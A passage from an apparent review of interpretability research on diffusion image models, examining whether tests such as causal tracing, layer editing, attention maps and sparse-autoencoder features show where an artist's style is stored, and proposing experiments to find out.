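Xu and colleagues acknowledge a related gap between what activates a feature and what its direction does to the picture. Choosing features by the patches that activate them improved control of the target in all 45 comparisons when the search emphasised the requested change, for example by subtracting "dress" from "red dress". But it didn't consistently reduce unwanted changes elsewhere.

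Suppressing a feature is better evidence than adding one, because suppression removes something that is already active when the prompt specifies the style. D-Scope's style test has the further advantage that its models generate a picture in one step, so the feature can't be responding to a partly generated Van Gogh-style image from an earlier step. The prompt must have activated it during that pass, directly or through earlier layers.

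The path from the name to the feature is still unknown. Features in the text encoder are closer to the name, but Shabalin and colleagues consider them less likely to reveal the concepts that the image network uses, and less useful for tracing circuits, chains of features in which each helps to activate the next. A circuit for Van Gogh would have to connect the vector at "Gogh" to features in the image network, and those features to visible strokes. Suppressing one feature in 40 Van Gogh pictures tests only the connection between that feature and the strokes.

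## Whether controlling a style shows where it is stored

Two studies of Stable Diffusion's U-Net seem to contradict each other. In 2023, Basu and colleagues corrupted the artist's name, then restored one layer at a time. The layers that could bring the style back were scattered through the network, and they concluded that cross-attention layers are not causally important. In 2024, Basu and colleagues withheld the name from two of the sixteen cross-attention layers. This weakened the style, and they concluded that those two layers control it.

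Restoring and withholding test different things, so their results can differ even when both experiments work perfectly. If both experiments showed where the model stores a style, their conclusions would contradict each other.

### Three layers and two tests

Imagine a network with three layers, A, B and C. Each layer sends a signal of 1 if it has the artist's name and 0 if it doesn't, and the picture has the artist's style if the output is 1. In one version of the network, any one layer is enough:

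$$\text{output}=\max(A,B,C)$$

In the other version, the style needs all three:

$$\text{output}=\min(A,B,C)$$

| Signals from A, B and C | Any one is enough | All three needed |
|---|---|---|
| Name intact (1, 1, 1) | Style | Style |
| Name corrupted (0, 0, 0) | No style | No style |
| One layer restored (1, 0, 0) | Style | No style |
| One layer removed (0, 1, 1) | Style | No style |

If any one of the three layers is enough to produce the style, someone who restores them one at a time will see the style return each time and conclude that it is distributed. Someone who removes them one at a time will see no change and may conclude that none of them matters. If the style needs all three layers, restoring only one will not bring it back, but removing any one will disrupt it, so every layer will seem to matter.

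Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) make the same point with AND and OR gates in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Restoring a part shows whether it is sufficient to bring a behaviour back, while removing it shows whether it is necessary, and neither result implies the other.

The U-Net's cross-attention layers don't match either version very well. Restoring one of them seldom brought the style back, so one isn't enough, but the style also depended much more on some layers than on others. A mixed network comes closer:

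$$\text{output}=\min(A,\max(B,C))$$

In this example, the style requires layer A and at least one of B and C, so restoring any single layer has no effect. Removing A destroys the style, but removing only B or only C has no effect. The restoring test therefore rules out all three layers, while the removing test identifies only A. Removing B and C together would also destroy the style, but LocoGen's search of adjacent layers would miss this if B and C were far apart.

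This formula shows that the two results are compatible, but Stable Diffusion may work differently. Real layers have partial effects and can compensate for each other. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study of language models in which backup components made up for about 70 per cent of what the disabled part had contributed. If cross-attention layers do something similar, the effect of withholding a name from two of them would be smaller than what those two normally contribute.

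There is some evidence for the "any one is enough" pattern elsewhere in the U-Net. Basu and colleagues report that in Stable Diffusion 2.1, any one of several layers can restore a corrupted picture of an object. They point out that an edit would then have to change all of them.

### What a restored layer brings with it

Layers can also form a chain in which A passes its result to B and B passes it to C. Restoring any of the three brings the style back, even if only A processed the name. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that a component's output copied from a clean run was computed with clean inputs from every layer before it.

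In an image model, the copied state also carries the results of the intact run's earlier generation steps. A modified experiment could exclude those results. At each step, researchers would run the U-Net with the intact prompt on the corrupted run's own latent, then copy one layer's output from that pass into the corrupted run. Copying the output of the first self-attention layer, which passed the published test for style, would then have no effect, because that layer comes before any text enters the U-Net.

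The two studies also tested different kinds of layer. Most of those in the 2023 study were self-attention, feed-forward and residual layers, which LocoGen couldn't find because they don't receive the prompt directly.

Restoring a residual layer is a much larger intervention than restoring a cross-attention layer. A residual layer outputs the full running state that the next layer receives, so copying its output carries over nearly everything the network has computed so far in that pass. A cross-attention layer outputs only an amount that is added to that state. This difference makes it less surprising that restoring a residual layer brought objects back even when every later cross-attention layer received noise instead of text.

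A failed restoration is also hard to interpret. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, warns that a clean value may be incompatible with the corrupted network around it. A cross-attention layer could be important and still fail the test because later layers can't use its output without the rest of the clean run.

### Storage, control and transmission

On a record player, the groove stores the music, the cable carries it to the speakers, and the volume knob controls how loud it is. Turning the knob down or cutting the cable silences the music. Sending the right signal through the cable brings the music back, even with no record on the player.

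Weights store an artist's style if training recorded in them what the artist's pictures look like. Activations transmit the style if they carry information about it between parts of the model during generation. A layer controls the style if changing the layer or its input changes the style of the generated image.

One layer can store a style, carry information about it and control whether it appears, but evidence for one of these roles isn't automatically evidence for the others. Restoring a layer supplies the right signal to the rest of the model, which could bring back a style stored elsewhere. Withholding the artist's name from a layer is closer to changing a control setting or blocking the signal, and either could remove a style that the layer doesn't store.

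### The dispute over editing language models

Researchers have tested the link between locating and editing more thoroughly in language models. They first traced facts, such as the Space Needle being in Seattle, mainly to feed-forward layers in the early and middle parts of the network. The ROME editing method could then replace a fact by rewriting one matrix in one of those layers, which seemed to confirm that the network stored the fact there.

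Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that the language model GPT-J could state correctly. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, an edit to a given layer should work better for facts with a strong tracing effect in that layer. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's usual target, and near zero in most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 per cent.

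The last comparison is weaker evidence against tracing than it seems, because ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also compared four editing methods on five tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. Across these, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points, even though much of the variation was still unexplained.

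They suggest this happens because an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They still think tracing shows where a model's activations carry information about a fact, but they treat where an edit will work best as a separate question.

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) presents a stronger challenge. Wang and Veitch studied a language model with 1,024 attention heads, 16 of which stood out because a simple classifier could tell from their activations whether an answer was truthful. An existing steering method made the model more truthful when applied to these heads and usually did little when applied to random ones. This would normally count as good evidence that the 16 heads encode truthfulness.

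They then trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. With these edits, random sets of 16 often did as well as the chosen set, which did about as well as fine-tuning across the whole model. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time, and five were each enough alone. Five separate heads can't each be the one place where the model stores truthfulness. Wang and Veitch conclude that a successful edit provides little or no evidence that the edited location encodes the behaviour.

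A trained edit brings in information from the examples of truthful answers it learned from, so it may create the behaviour instead of using something already present. This is another way an edit could succeed in a place that stored nothing relevant, which supports the conclusion that controlling a behaviour doesn't show where it is stored.

### When the right location does help

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) agree that tracing is a poor guide to editing but think a better kind of localisation can help. They worked with three language models and facts such as which sport an athlete plays. Some layers add the sport to the vector for the athlete's name (the lookup stage), and later parts of the model turn that information into an answer (the extraction stage).

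Edits to the lookup layers held up better than the alternatives when the researchers made the questions multiple choice, and when they retrained the model on half of the edited facts and tested it on the other half. Edits guided by tracing often did no better than updating the whole model. Guo and colleagues found that these edits changed the extraction stage more than the lookup stage, so the model might still look up the fact and express it in another way.

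None of these studies has an independent record of where the information is stored. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (*LACUNA*, 2026) point out that checking one localisation method against another only shows whether the two agree. They created such a record by training language models on the personal details of invented people, such as phone numbers and email addresses. They divided the people into six groups and let training on each group's details change only that group's randomly chosen 5 per cent of the eligible weights.

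They then used existing unlearning methods to remove the details of half the groups. The methods did well when judged by the models' answers, but they targeted weights very imprecisely, and attacks could bring the details back. When the researchers supplied the correct weights, even a simple method erased the details and resisted these attacks.

So the location of information can matter a great deal for erasing it, even though a successful edit is poor evidence of that location. But ordinary training doesn't confine a person's details to a random 5 per cent of the weights, so the experiment doesn't show that information normally has such a clear location.

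### How much applies to pictures

The arguments about what a test can show also apply to image models, but the numerical results don't. Hase and colleagues limit their conclusions to short factual prompts in English, two language models and certain methods of tracing and editing. A factual prompt also has a correct answer, while many different pictures can be good imitations of Van Gogh.

In a U-Net, one layer may also be less able to override the others, because the layers work at different resolutions and an edit to a coarse layer can affect fine strokes only through later layers.

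In one result for image models, however, tracing and editing seem to point to the same place. Tracing picked out the first self-attention layer of Stable Diffusion's text encoder, and the one-matrix edit worked there but failed in the other eleven. But that edit only makes a layer respond to "Van Gogh" as it would to "painting". ROME instead searches for a change that produces the desired answer, and Wang and Veitch's edits were trained for the desired behaviour. An edit trained in the same way might succeed in some of the other eleven layers, so the one-matrix edit's failure there is fairly weak evidence that the first layer is special.

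The same control is needed for LocoGen's layers. Basu and colleagues report that editing only the layers they had located worked better than editing all the layers, which supports their choice as a practical one. To show that the two layers are special, researchers would have to train the best edit for many other pairs of layers and compare the results. This comparison could matter a lot, because in the test of CAPE, weakening random directions produced more than half of the drop in style score.

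### Which claims each test supports

| Test | What success supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring a layer's output | Transmission: the output carries enough information to bring the style back | Which earlier layers or steps produced the information |
| Withholding the name from some layers | Control: the style depends on the name reaching those layers | Whether it also depends on other layers, and which weights produce the brushwork |
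| Editing a layer's weights | Control: a change there can alter the response to the name | Whether an edit elsewhere would work equally well |

None of these tests is enough to show where a style is stored. Researchers also have to look for other ways to produce the style after an edit. Basu and colleagues did this with their text-encoder edit for Van Gogh. The edit blocked his style for most paraphrases and misspellings of his name, but "Starry Night painting" still produced it.

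They also suggest that an attacker could bring the style back by fine-tuning only the text encoder on captioned Van Gogh paintings. This would be a useful test of where the style is stored. If the style returned with the U-Net's weights unchanged, those weights must already have been able to produce it, given suitable text vectors.

A version of the LACUNA experiment would be a more direct check. Researchers could teach an image model the style of an invented painter by training only a few chosen layers of the U-Net, then see whether causal tracing or LocoGen finds those layers.

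## Whether the models separate style from subject matter

An invented painter's pictures would still need a subject. If every training picture showed a lighthouse, the model would learn lighthouses along with the brushwork, and a search for the layers that produce the painter's style might instead find those that produce lighthouses.

Real artists' names raise the same difficulty, because a name may bring a palette, a type of face, favourite motifs such as the *Starry Night* sky, and a way of arranging a scene. These could depend on different layers and appear at different steps, so Rembrandt's style might have no single location in the model. Most experiments so far treat a name as the source of a style separable from the subject. LocoGen replaced the name with "painting" and treated whatever went missing as style, and concept erasure often does much the same.

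If a model separated style from subject matter, it could change one without changing the other. Rembrandt's name would alter the light and the paint in a picture of a cow just as it does in a picture of a teapot, and the cow would stay an ordinary cow. Ferrara and colleagues studied whether the artist's name and the word for the subject get attention from different regions of the picture, which is easier to measure.

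### How DAAM builds an attention map

Their maps come from DAAM (diffusion attentive attribution maps), a method from *What the DAAM* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2022). (This is a different group from the one behind *StyleProtect*.) In each head of a cross-attention layer, the attention weights for one token form a small map, bright where the image takes in a lot of that token's value vector. DAAM enlarges all of a token's maps to the size of the finished picture and adds them up:

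$$D_k[x,y]=\sum_{t,i,l}\tilde F^{(i)}_{t,l,k}[x,y]$$

Here F̃ is the enlarged map for token k from head l of layer i at step t, and D is the token's heat map. A threshold then turns the heat map into a mask that includes or excludes each pixel. Tang and colleagues got the best results by keeping pixels with at least 40 per cent of the map's highest value.

The maps work fairly well for objects. The researchers outlined the objects in 100 pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.0 by hand. For common objects, the overlap between outlines and masks averaged 0.65, where 1 is a perfect match. Marking the whole picture scored 0.20, and the best system trained for the task scored 0.84. A word like "running" has no correct outline, so the researchers asked people to rate the maps for other kinds of word. People rated the maps for adjectives, verbs and proper nouns as about "good", which the researchers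 take only as evidence that the maps are plausible. An artist's name is a proper noun, but the rated words came from captions of everyday photographs, and it is hard to say which region would be right for "Monet".

Summing the maps also hides differences between heads and between steps. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) points out that different heads respond to different visual concepts, while DAAM combines the maps from all heads. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) keeps the maps for different steps separate, which could matter for artists' names if they affect the layout early and the brushwork late.

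### The Cow of Rembrandt

Ferrara and colleagues combined 80 everyday subjects with 50 styles (23 artists and 27 movements) in four wordings, such as "a painting of a giraffe in the Monet style" and "a Monet painting of a giraffe". This gave 16,000 prompts for SDXL. For each picture they made one mask for the subject, C, and one for the style, S, and computed

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{|C\cap S|}{|C\cup S|}$$

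which is the number of pixels in both masks divided by the number in at least one. If the masks have 40 and 50 pixels and share 10, they cover 80 pixels between them, and the overlap is 10/80 = 0.125.

Any two words in a prompt overlap to some extent, so the researchers also computed a baseline. They paired the subject and the style with each other word in the prompt, such as "a" and "painting", and averaged the overlaps. The separation score, Δ, is the baseline minus the overlap between subject and style. With a baseline of 0.40, the example above has a Δ of 0.275. A negative Δ means subject and style overlap more than the other pairs do on average.

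On average, subject and style overlapped less than the baseline at every threshold the researchers tried, by 0.64 standard deviations. The scores below use a fixed threshold of 0.4 and show the three highest and three lowest averages in each group:

| Subject | Δ | Artist | Δ | Movement | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giraffe | 0.43 | Dürer | 0.35 | New Realism | 0.39 |
| Banana | 0.39 | Sargent | 0.33 | Rococo | 0.38 |
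| Sheep | 0.37 | Dalí | 0.29 | Minimalism | 0.35 |
| Hot dog | 0.04 | Van Gogh | 0.12 | Abstract Expressionism | 0.11 |
| Bed | 0.04 | Kirchner | 0.09 | Expressionism | 0.09 |
| Person | 0.03 | Rembrandt | −0.07 | Baroque | 0.07 |

Rembrandt is the only artist with a negative average. The standard deviation of his scores is 0.17, so about a third of his pictures would score above zero if the scores followed a bell curve, although the paper calls positive scores under his name rare. The choice of subject changes the score about as much as the choice of artist, so the artist's name alone doesn't explain a low Δ.

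Ferrara and colleagues also report that figurative movements score higher than abstract ones. In their own figures, however, Baroque painting, which is figurative, has the lowest score of all, and Minimalism, which is mostly abstract, has one of the highest.

For the prompt "A cow with Rembrandt style", SDXL put clothes on the cow, and the map for the style covered part of the clothes. A picture of a carrot in the style of Raphael Kirchner, who mostly painted women, included a female figure. Ferrara and colleagues suggest that when a subject often appears with a style in the training data, the model may learn the subject as part of the style.

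These two pictures are good evidence that an artist's name can bring subject matter along with style. This evidence doesn't depend on the maps, since anyone can see the clothes and the woman. But two pictures don't show how often this happens. Someone could count how many of the study's 320 pictures made with Kirchner's name contain a woman the prompt didn't request.

"Rembrandt" combined with "person" was an exception, with a positive Δ. The paper attributes this to Rembrandt's many self-portraits, which would make his name attend strongly to faces and human forms. But this attention should increase the overlap with "person", not reduce it, unless the map for "person" falls mostly outside the face.

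### Why separate regions don't mean separate concepts

A style normally covers the whole canvas. If SDXL treated Dürer's style as independent of the subject, his name should affect the giraffe's neck as much as the sky behind it, and the masks for the name and the giraffe should overlap a good deal. A high Δ is therefore odd evidence for a conceptual separation. When a name adds a woman next to a carrot, the name and the carrot can also have separate regions, even though the name has clearly brought in subject matter.

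The way attention works also pushes Δ upwards. At each position the weights for all the tokens add up to one, so where "giraffe" has a high weight, the other words must have less. In an extreme case, the mask for "giraffe" would cover exactly the animal and the mask for every other word would cover exactly the background. The overlap between subject and style would then be 0. In the baseline, the overlap with each remaining word would be 0 for "giraffe" and 1 for the style, which averages to 0.5. Δ would therefore be 0.5, and it would still be 0.5 if any other word replaced the artist's name.

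Real maps are less extreme, but the study has no control for this. An obvious control would be to replace the artist's name with an ordinary phrase, as in "a giraffe in the morning", and see whether Δ is lower.

The overlap can also be low even when the area linked to the artist's name covers the entire subject. If a subject mask of 10 pixels lies wholly inside a style mask of 80, the overlap is 10/80 = 0.125, the same as in the earlier example. Ferrara and colleagues also tried thresholds that make both masks the same size, and the average overlap was still below the baseline, which partly addresses this problem. But the scores for individual artists and subjects come from the fixed threshold, so a giraffe may score higher than a bed partly because it fills less of the picture.

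Similar text vectors are another possible cause of overlap. *Text Embedding is Not All You Need* (2024) found that words with similar vectors tend to get similar attention maps, though less so as generation goes on. If the vector for "Rembrandt" is unusually close to the vectors for many subjects, his negative score could reflect that rather than how the model generates images. Comparing the vectors of the 23 names with those of the 80 subjects would be an easy way to test this.

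Finally, the researchers rescale each map before they apply the threshold, so a name with hardly any effect can still get a large mask. *Attend-and-Excite* (2023) describes a related failure in which a model leaves out a frog named in the prompt. The map for "frog" then highlights irrelevant parts of the picture, and the paper calls such maps misleading as explanations.

### Attention and influence

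One of Tang and colleagues' own experiments shows that a map can leave out much of a word's effect on a picture. They generated a picture of a rusty shovel in a clean shed, then replaced "rusty" with "metallic" or "wooden" while keeping all the cross-attention maps from the first picture. The shed turned grey or wooden along with the shovel. When they varied the colour of a car, the street also took on some of the colour. Since the maps stayed the same, the change must have started with the value vectors. In the same way, "Monet" and "Van Gogh" could have identical maps and still produce very different pictures.

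One reason not to dismiss the maps is that the map for a prompt's subject can reflect another word in the prompt. In *Towards Understanding Cross and Self-Attention in Stable Diffusion for Text-Guided Image Editing*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained small classifiers to identify which of ten colours a prompt contained from a single word's attention map. With prompts like "a red car", accuracy from the map for "car" averaged 43 per cent for the five colours they list, while accuracy from the map for "a" was about 10 per cent, no better than guessing. If this is also true of artists' names, the map for "cow" already reflects the word "Rembrandt", and comparing the two words' maps can't cleanly separate their effects on the picture.

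Liu and colleagues also changed the prompt while keeping the cross-attention maps of the original picture, and a black car did not turn coral. Under similar conditions, cars did change colour in Tang and colleagues' pictures. Both results come from example pictures, so it is still unclear how much the maps constrain a picture's look.

By contrast, the classifiers could hardly recover colours from self-attention maps. But when Liu and colleagues carried over the self-attention maps from layers 4 to 14, the new picture kept the old one's layout and shapes while the new prompt changed the rest. Researchers could use this method to test whether the parts of a bundle can be separated. They could generate a plain cow, carry over its self-attention maps, and add Rembrandt's name to the prompt. If the light and paint changed but the clothes no longer appeared, the clothes would depend on a part of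 the process that the paint doesn't need.

### Measuring what the name changes

Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Diffusion via Information Decomposition*, compared each word's attention map with the effect of removing that word from the caption. They ran Stable Diffusion 2.1 in reverse on real captioned photographs to find the noise that would produce each one, then regenerated the photograph with one word missing. Removing some words made no difference, even though their attention maps highlighted a related object. In a photograph of a woman in a hospital, leaving out "bed" changed nothing, presumably because "hospital" already implies a bed.

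This shows that a strong attention map for a word does not reliably predict the effect of removing that word. The model may still use "bed", because two words can supply the same information.

As an alternative, Kong and colleagues measure how much a word changes the model's noise estimate:

$$i(x;y\mid c)=\tfrac12\int\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert\hat\epsilon_\alpha(x_\alpha\mid c)-\hat\epsilon_\alpha(x_\alpha\mid y,c)\big\rVert^2\,d\alpha$$

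Here x is the image, y is the word, c is the rest of the caption, and α sets the amount of noise in x_α. The model estimates the noise once without the word and once with it, and the measure adds up the squared differences over all noise levels. The measure predicted the size of the change in a picture much better than attention did.

For artists' names, the measure's main advantage is that it includes every route from the name to the picture. DAAM's map for "Rembrandt", by contrast, covers only the image's attention to the name's own tokens. It leaves out SDXL's pooled embedding, the end token and padding, and any change the name makes to other words' vectors. If the name in "a Rembrandt painting of a cow" changed the vector for "cow", as "table" changed the one for "pool" in the work of Kaplan and colleagues, DAAM would attribute the effect to "cow".

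The measure can also be split by position to give a map. These maps were least reliable when one word changed the whole picture, as an artist's name often does. In one such example, the new measure's map had a correlation of 0.25 with the actual change at each pixel, and the attention map had a correlation of −0.21. In an example where the change was local, both correlations were above 0.7. Kong and colleagues explain that a small difference at an early step can spread across the whole image by the last step.

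Neither kind of map shows whether two words together produce something that neither would produce alone. *DiffusionPID* (2024) uses partial information decomposition, which is meant to distinguish the words' joint contributions from their separate ones. The clothes on the cow may be a joint contribution, since Rembrandt's name probably doesn't add clothes to a picture of a carrot.

Tests on diffusion transformers also weaken the link between attention and influence. In *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, Wu and Summa (2026) tested Stable Diffusion 3 by blocking the position that received the most attention, separately for each head and step. These positions were mostly in the text. Over 553 prompts, blocking the top position in one layer or in three changed the average CLIP score by less than 0.001. However, it changed the pictures about six times as much as blocking the same number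 of random positions did.

So the most attended positions matter little for whether the picture fits the prompt, but they affect how it looks. Whether they carry style is unclear, because the measure of change counts any visible difference, including a moved object, and the prompts didn't test artists' names. *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (2026) reports that discouraging attention to such positions in FLUX.1 and Z-Image had similarly small effects on quality scores, and warns against reading these as isolated causal effects.

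### Attempts to pull style and subject apart

Style transfer, which repaints one picture in the style of another, requires a way to separate style from content. *SCAdapter* (2025) starts from CLIP's image vectors, which contain both. It averages the vectors of pictures that show the same content in different styles and treats the average as the content. It then subtracts this average from a picture's vector and treats the remainder as the style.

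The subtraction is useful for style transfer, but it defines style as whatever is left over. If Rembrandt's cow wears clothes and the average cow doesn't, the clothes count as style along with the way the cow is painted.

Measuring content separately from style would help, but no clean measure exists. *Contrastive-Augmented Flow Matching for Style-Content Disentanglement* (2026) notes that CLIP and DINO represent content well but often preserve stylistic bias. It also finds that SCFlow, an earlier method built to separate style from content, can let information leak between them. So if a picture's content score falls after someone adds "Rembrandt" to a prompt for a cow, the cow itself may have changed, or only the style may have.

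The best evidence that a diffusion transformer separates style from content to some degree is still the experiment in *SplitFlux*, in which a second prompt given to blocks 30 to 57 of FLUX changed the style but not the content. Even so, extracting the content of a single image and placing it in a new scene required specially trained add-ons, one of them designed to preserve the subject's identity. The block experiment could also test directly whether an artist's name bundles style with subject matter. Researchers would choose an artist whose name FLUX responds to and who has a favourite motif, give the name only to blocks 30 to 57, and check whether the motif appears along with the brushwork.

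## What a convincing explanation would have to show

If researchers gave an artist's name only to the later blocks of FLUX and got the artist's brushwork without the favourite motif, they would know where that model separates the two, but not what those blocks compute or whether another artist's name works the same way. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a paper on the philosophy of interpretability, adopts a higher standard from Ayonrinde and Jaburi. Under that standard, a mechanistic explanation has to describe the network itself and not the sampling method around it, refer to things that really exist in the network, trace a continuous causal chain from the input to the result, and make falsifiable predictions.

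A companion paper, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), adds that an explanation can match a model's outputs without matching its internal steps. For example, the rule "Van Gogh's name adds swirls to skies" might predict many pictures correctly, whether the swirls come from the text vector or from the image network.

### Eight tests

For artists' names, these standards lead to eight tests:

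1. The style measure is independent of the model. The CLIP score fails this test in Stable Diffusion, which uses CLIP as its text encoder. Researchers also have to check the measure on the model's ordinary pictures before using it to judge an intervention. When Xu and colleagues tried an existing style classifier on pictures from their two models, it was right only about 10 per cent of the time. Classifiers trained on each model's own pictures reached 77.5 and 66.7 per cent.

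2. Removing the proposed mechanism removes the style. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of interpretability research, gives this as the test of whether a component is necessary. The test also needs a control of similar size, because any large disturbance can lower a style score.

3. Inserting the mechanism without the name produces the style. Here the question is whether the mechanism is sufficient, which removal can't show, as the three-layer example illustrated. A strict version, which *From Approximation to Emergence* calls a completeness test, replaces everything outside the explanation with baseline values. For Van Gogh, researchers would copy only the proposed mechanism's activations into a run with a neutral prompt.

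4. Other artists stay unchanged. Otherwise the mechanism might simply make any picture more painterly. If the mechanism consists of shared features, researchers would have to list beforehand the artists they expect it to affect, and the others should stay the same.

5. The result holds across subjects, seeds and wordings. A mechanism found only in pictures of houses might have more to do with houses than with the artist. Verma and colleagues found that imitation scores varied little between their prompts, however many training images an artist had. That is encouraging, but prompts such as "A painting in the style of X" leave the subject open.

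6. The explanation predicts in advance which names fail and which motifs intrude. It is easy to explain a cypress after seeing it, so researchers should write down their prediction before generating the picture.

7. The explanation links the mechanism to training. It should identify the kind of captioned pictures that produced the mechanism, and changing those pictures or captions should change the mechanism in a predictable way.

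8. The mechanism exists in more than one kind of model, for example in a U-Net with cross-attention and in a transformer with joint attention. An explanation that fails this test may still be correct for one design.

### How the main studies rate

In the table, "partly" means a study met the test in a weaker form or only in some cases. "No" includes tests that the researchers didn't attempt, often because they had a different aim. Results about objects alone don't count.

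| Study | Independent measure | Removal | Insertion | Other artists | Subjects, seeds, wordings | Prediction | Training | Kinds of model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basu and colleagues, 2023 | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
| Basu and colleagues, 2024 | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Zarei and colleagues | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly |
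| Zhang and colleagues | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Xu and colleagues | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Chefer and colleagues | No | Partly | No | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Ferrara and colleagues | No | No | No | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Su and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Verma and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |

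Only six of the 72 ratings are "yes", and three of those are for the work of Su and colleagues, who weren't looking for a mechanism. Some of the "partly" ratings are debatable, but the columns for insertion, prediction and training would be nearly empty under any reasonable standard.

The ratings also can't be added up across studies. A successful removal in Stable Diffusion's text encoder and a good style measure for SANA-Sprint come from different models, and together they don't explain how a name works in either one.

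### An experiment with 40 artists

One experiment could apply most of these tests to the same artists. Stable Diffusion 1.5 is a good model to start with, because researchers can search its training captions and have already studied many of its parts. The experiment would use 20 famous and 20 little-known artists, ten subjects and five seeds, which gives 40 × 10 × 5 = 2,000 images per condition. There are four conditions:

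| Condition | Example prompt |
|---|---|
| Real name | a bridge in the style of Isaac Levitan |
| Invented name | a bridge in the style of Igor Levatin |
| Description without a name | a bridge painted in muted greens, with soft evening light and broad brushwork |
| Neutral prompt | a painting of a bridge |

The invented name should have about as many tokens as the real one, sound as if it came from the same country, and be absent from the training captions. For Levitan, it would show the effect of any Russian-sounding name. If people match the pictures to Levitan 10 per cent of the time with the neutral prompt, 25 per cent with the invented name and 60 per cent with the real one, then 15 of the 50 percentage points that the real name adds don't depend on the model having learned anything about Levitan.

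Prompting with a description of the style, without the artist's name, tests whether the model can produce the style without the name. If the description works and the name doesn't, the model can produce the style but hasn't associated it with the artist. If both fail, the result is harder to interpret, because the description may be poor.

Each artist needs a separate set of five seeds, shared by all four conditions. If every artist had the same five seeds, the neutral condition would consist of the same 50 pictures repeated 40 times. Repeating the experiment without guidance would also help separate the network's own response to the name from the sampler's amplification of it.

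Raters who don't know the prompts should choose between the named artist and a close neighbour for each picture, and record unrequested motifs separately. With 50 independent pictures per artist, the estimated frequency of a motif that appears half the time would have a standard error of about seven percentage points. Conclusions about artists in general would be less precise. If a result held for 16 of the 20 famous artists, the 95 per cent interval would run from about 56 to 94 per cent.

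These four conditions measure what the name adds, but most of the five views are about what happens inside the model. To test those views, researchers would rerun the invented-name prompts and insert parts of the model's processing of the real name. Each intervention adds 2,000 images. In the table below, "the gap" is the difference in style score between the real and the invented name.

| View | Result that would favour it |
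|---|---|
| Number of training images | The gap grows with an artist's image count, even among equally famous artists, and nearly disappears below the imitation threshold. |
| Text encoder | Across the 780 possible pairs of artists, the similarity of the name vectors predicts how alike the pictures look, even after accounting for image counts. A vector halfway between two names gives a style halfway between them. |
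| A few layers | Giving the real name to the same three of the 16 cross-attention layers closes at least 80 per cent of the gap for most artists. Random sets of three layers do much worse. |
| Spread across the network | Any three layers close only about a fifth of the gap, and the share rises steadily as more layers receive the name. |
| Reusable features | Features found with half of the artists can reproduce the styles of the other half when combined in new proportions. Descriptions activate many of the same features as names. |

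More than one of these results could occur. For example, the number of training images might determine how well a model learns a set of reusable features. The 80 per cent figure is arbitrary, but it should be set in advance so that nobody can adjust it to fit the result. Researchers should also look for a mechanism using only half the artists and subjects, then publish their predictions for the other half before generating those pictures.

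### Training a model on exchanged names

The experiment with 40 artists uses a finished model, so it can't show that the captions caused the effect. Training a small model from scratch could test this directly.

Researchers could carry out the earlier thought experiment about Monet and Van Gogh by training two image networks with the same starting weights, the same pictures and the same fixed CLIP text encoder. One would train on the correct captions and the other on captions with the two names swapped. If the second model produces Monet's brushwork, palette and motifs when prompted with "Van Gogh", the captions determine what the name does, and CLIP's earlier associations contribute little.

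If the model trained on Monet's paintings captioned "Van Gogh" produces Monet's brushwork with a few cypresses, the cypresses can't come from those paintings. A likely source is the text encoder, which may give "Van Gogh" and "cypress" similar vectors. If its pictures still look mostly like Van Gogh's, either the encoder's associations are very strong or the training was too short. The model trained with correct captions would help to decide between these, since it should have learned both styles in the same number of steps if the training was long enough.

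A third model could be trained on captions in which the two artists' names are swapped at random half of the time, so that the captions don't indicate which of the two painted a picture. If "Van Gogh" still tended to produce Van Gogh's style, that tendency would have to come from somewhere else, most likely the encoder.

The choice of encoder matters here. If the encoder starts from random weights, swapping the names is little more than relabelling, so their effects will almost certainly swap too. This version would only check that the experiment works.

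The first two models would also help test localisation methods. Zarei and colleagues point out that there are no benchmarks with known answers for where a model holds its knowledge, and suggest creating synthetic datasets to provide them. Exchanging the captions would produce two models trained on the same pictures that differ only in what the names mean, although it wouldn't determine where the knowledge goes. If both models have the same features for broken dabs of colour and only the path from the name has changed, that would support the view that names combine reusable features. A small model may learn differently from one trained on billions of images, so even a clear result would need checking at a larger scale.

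### Several methods on one model

Studies of artists' names usually use their own code, prompts and models, so when two results disagree, it is hard to tell whether the methods or the models are responsible. DreamReader, the toolkit from Prakash and colleagues, makes it possible to run several methods on the same model. The user chooses a part of the model and the generation steps at which to intervene, then one of four workflows:

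- Localisation scales, corrupts or switches off activations and ranks the parts of the model by the effect on the picture.
- Steering changes activations to add or suppress a concept, for example along a learned direction.
- Feature analysis trains a sparse autoencoder and then weakens or strengthens its features.
- Stitching trains a small network to translate activations from one model, or one part of a model, into those of another.

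The toolkit records the model version, prompts, seeds and settings. A researcher could use localisation to find the layers that matter most for "Monet", train a sparse autoencoder on one of them, and suppress the features most associated with the name, using the same seeds throughout. If the layer passed the removal test but suppressing those features had little effect, the feature list would probably be incomplete.

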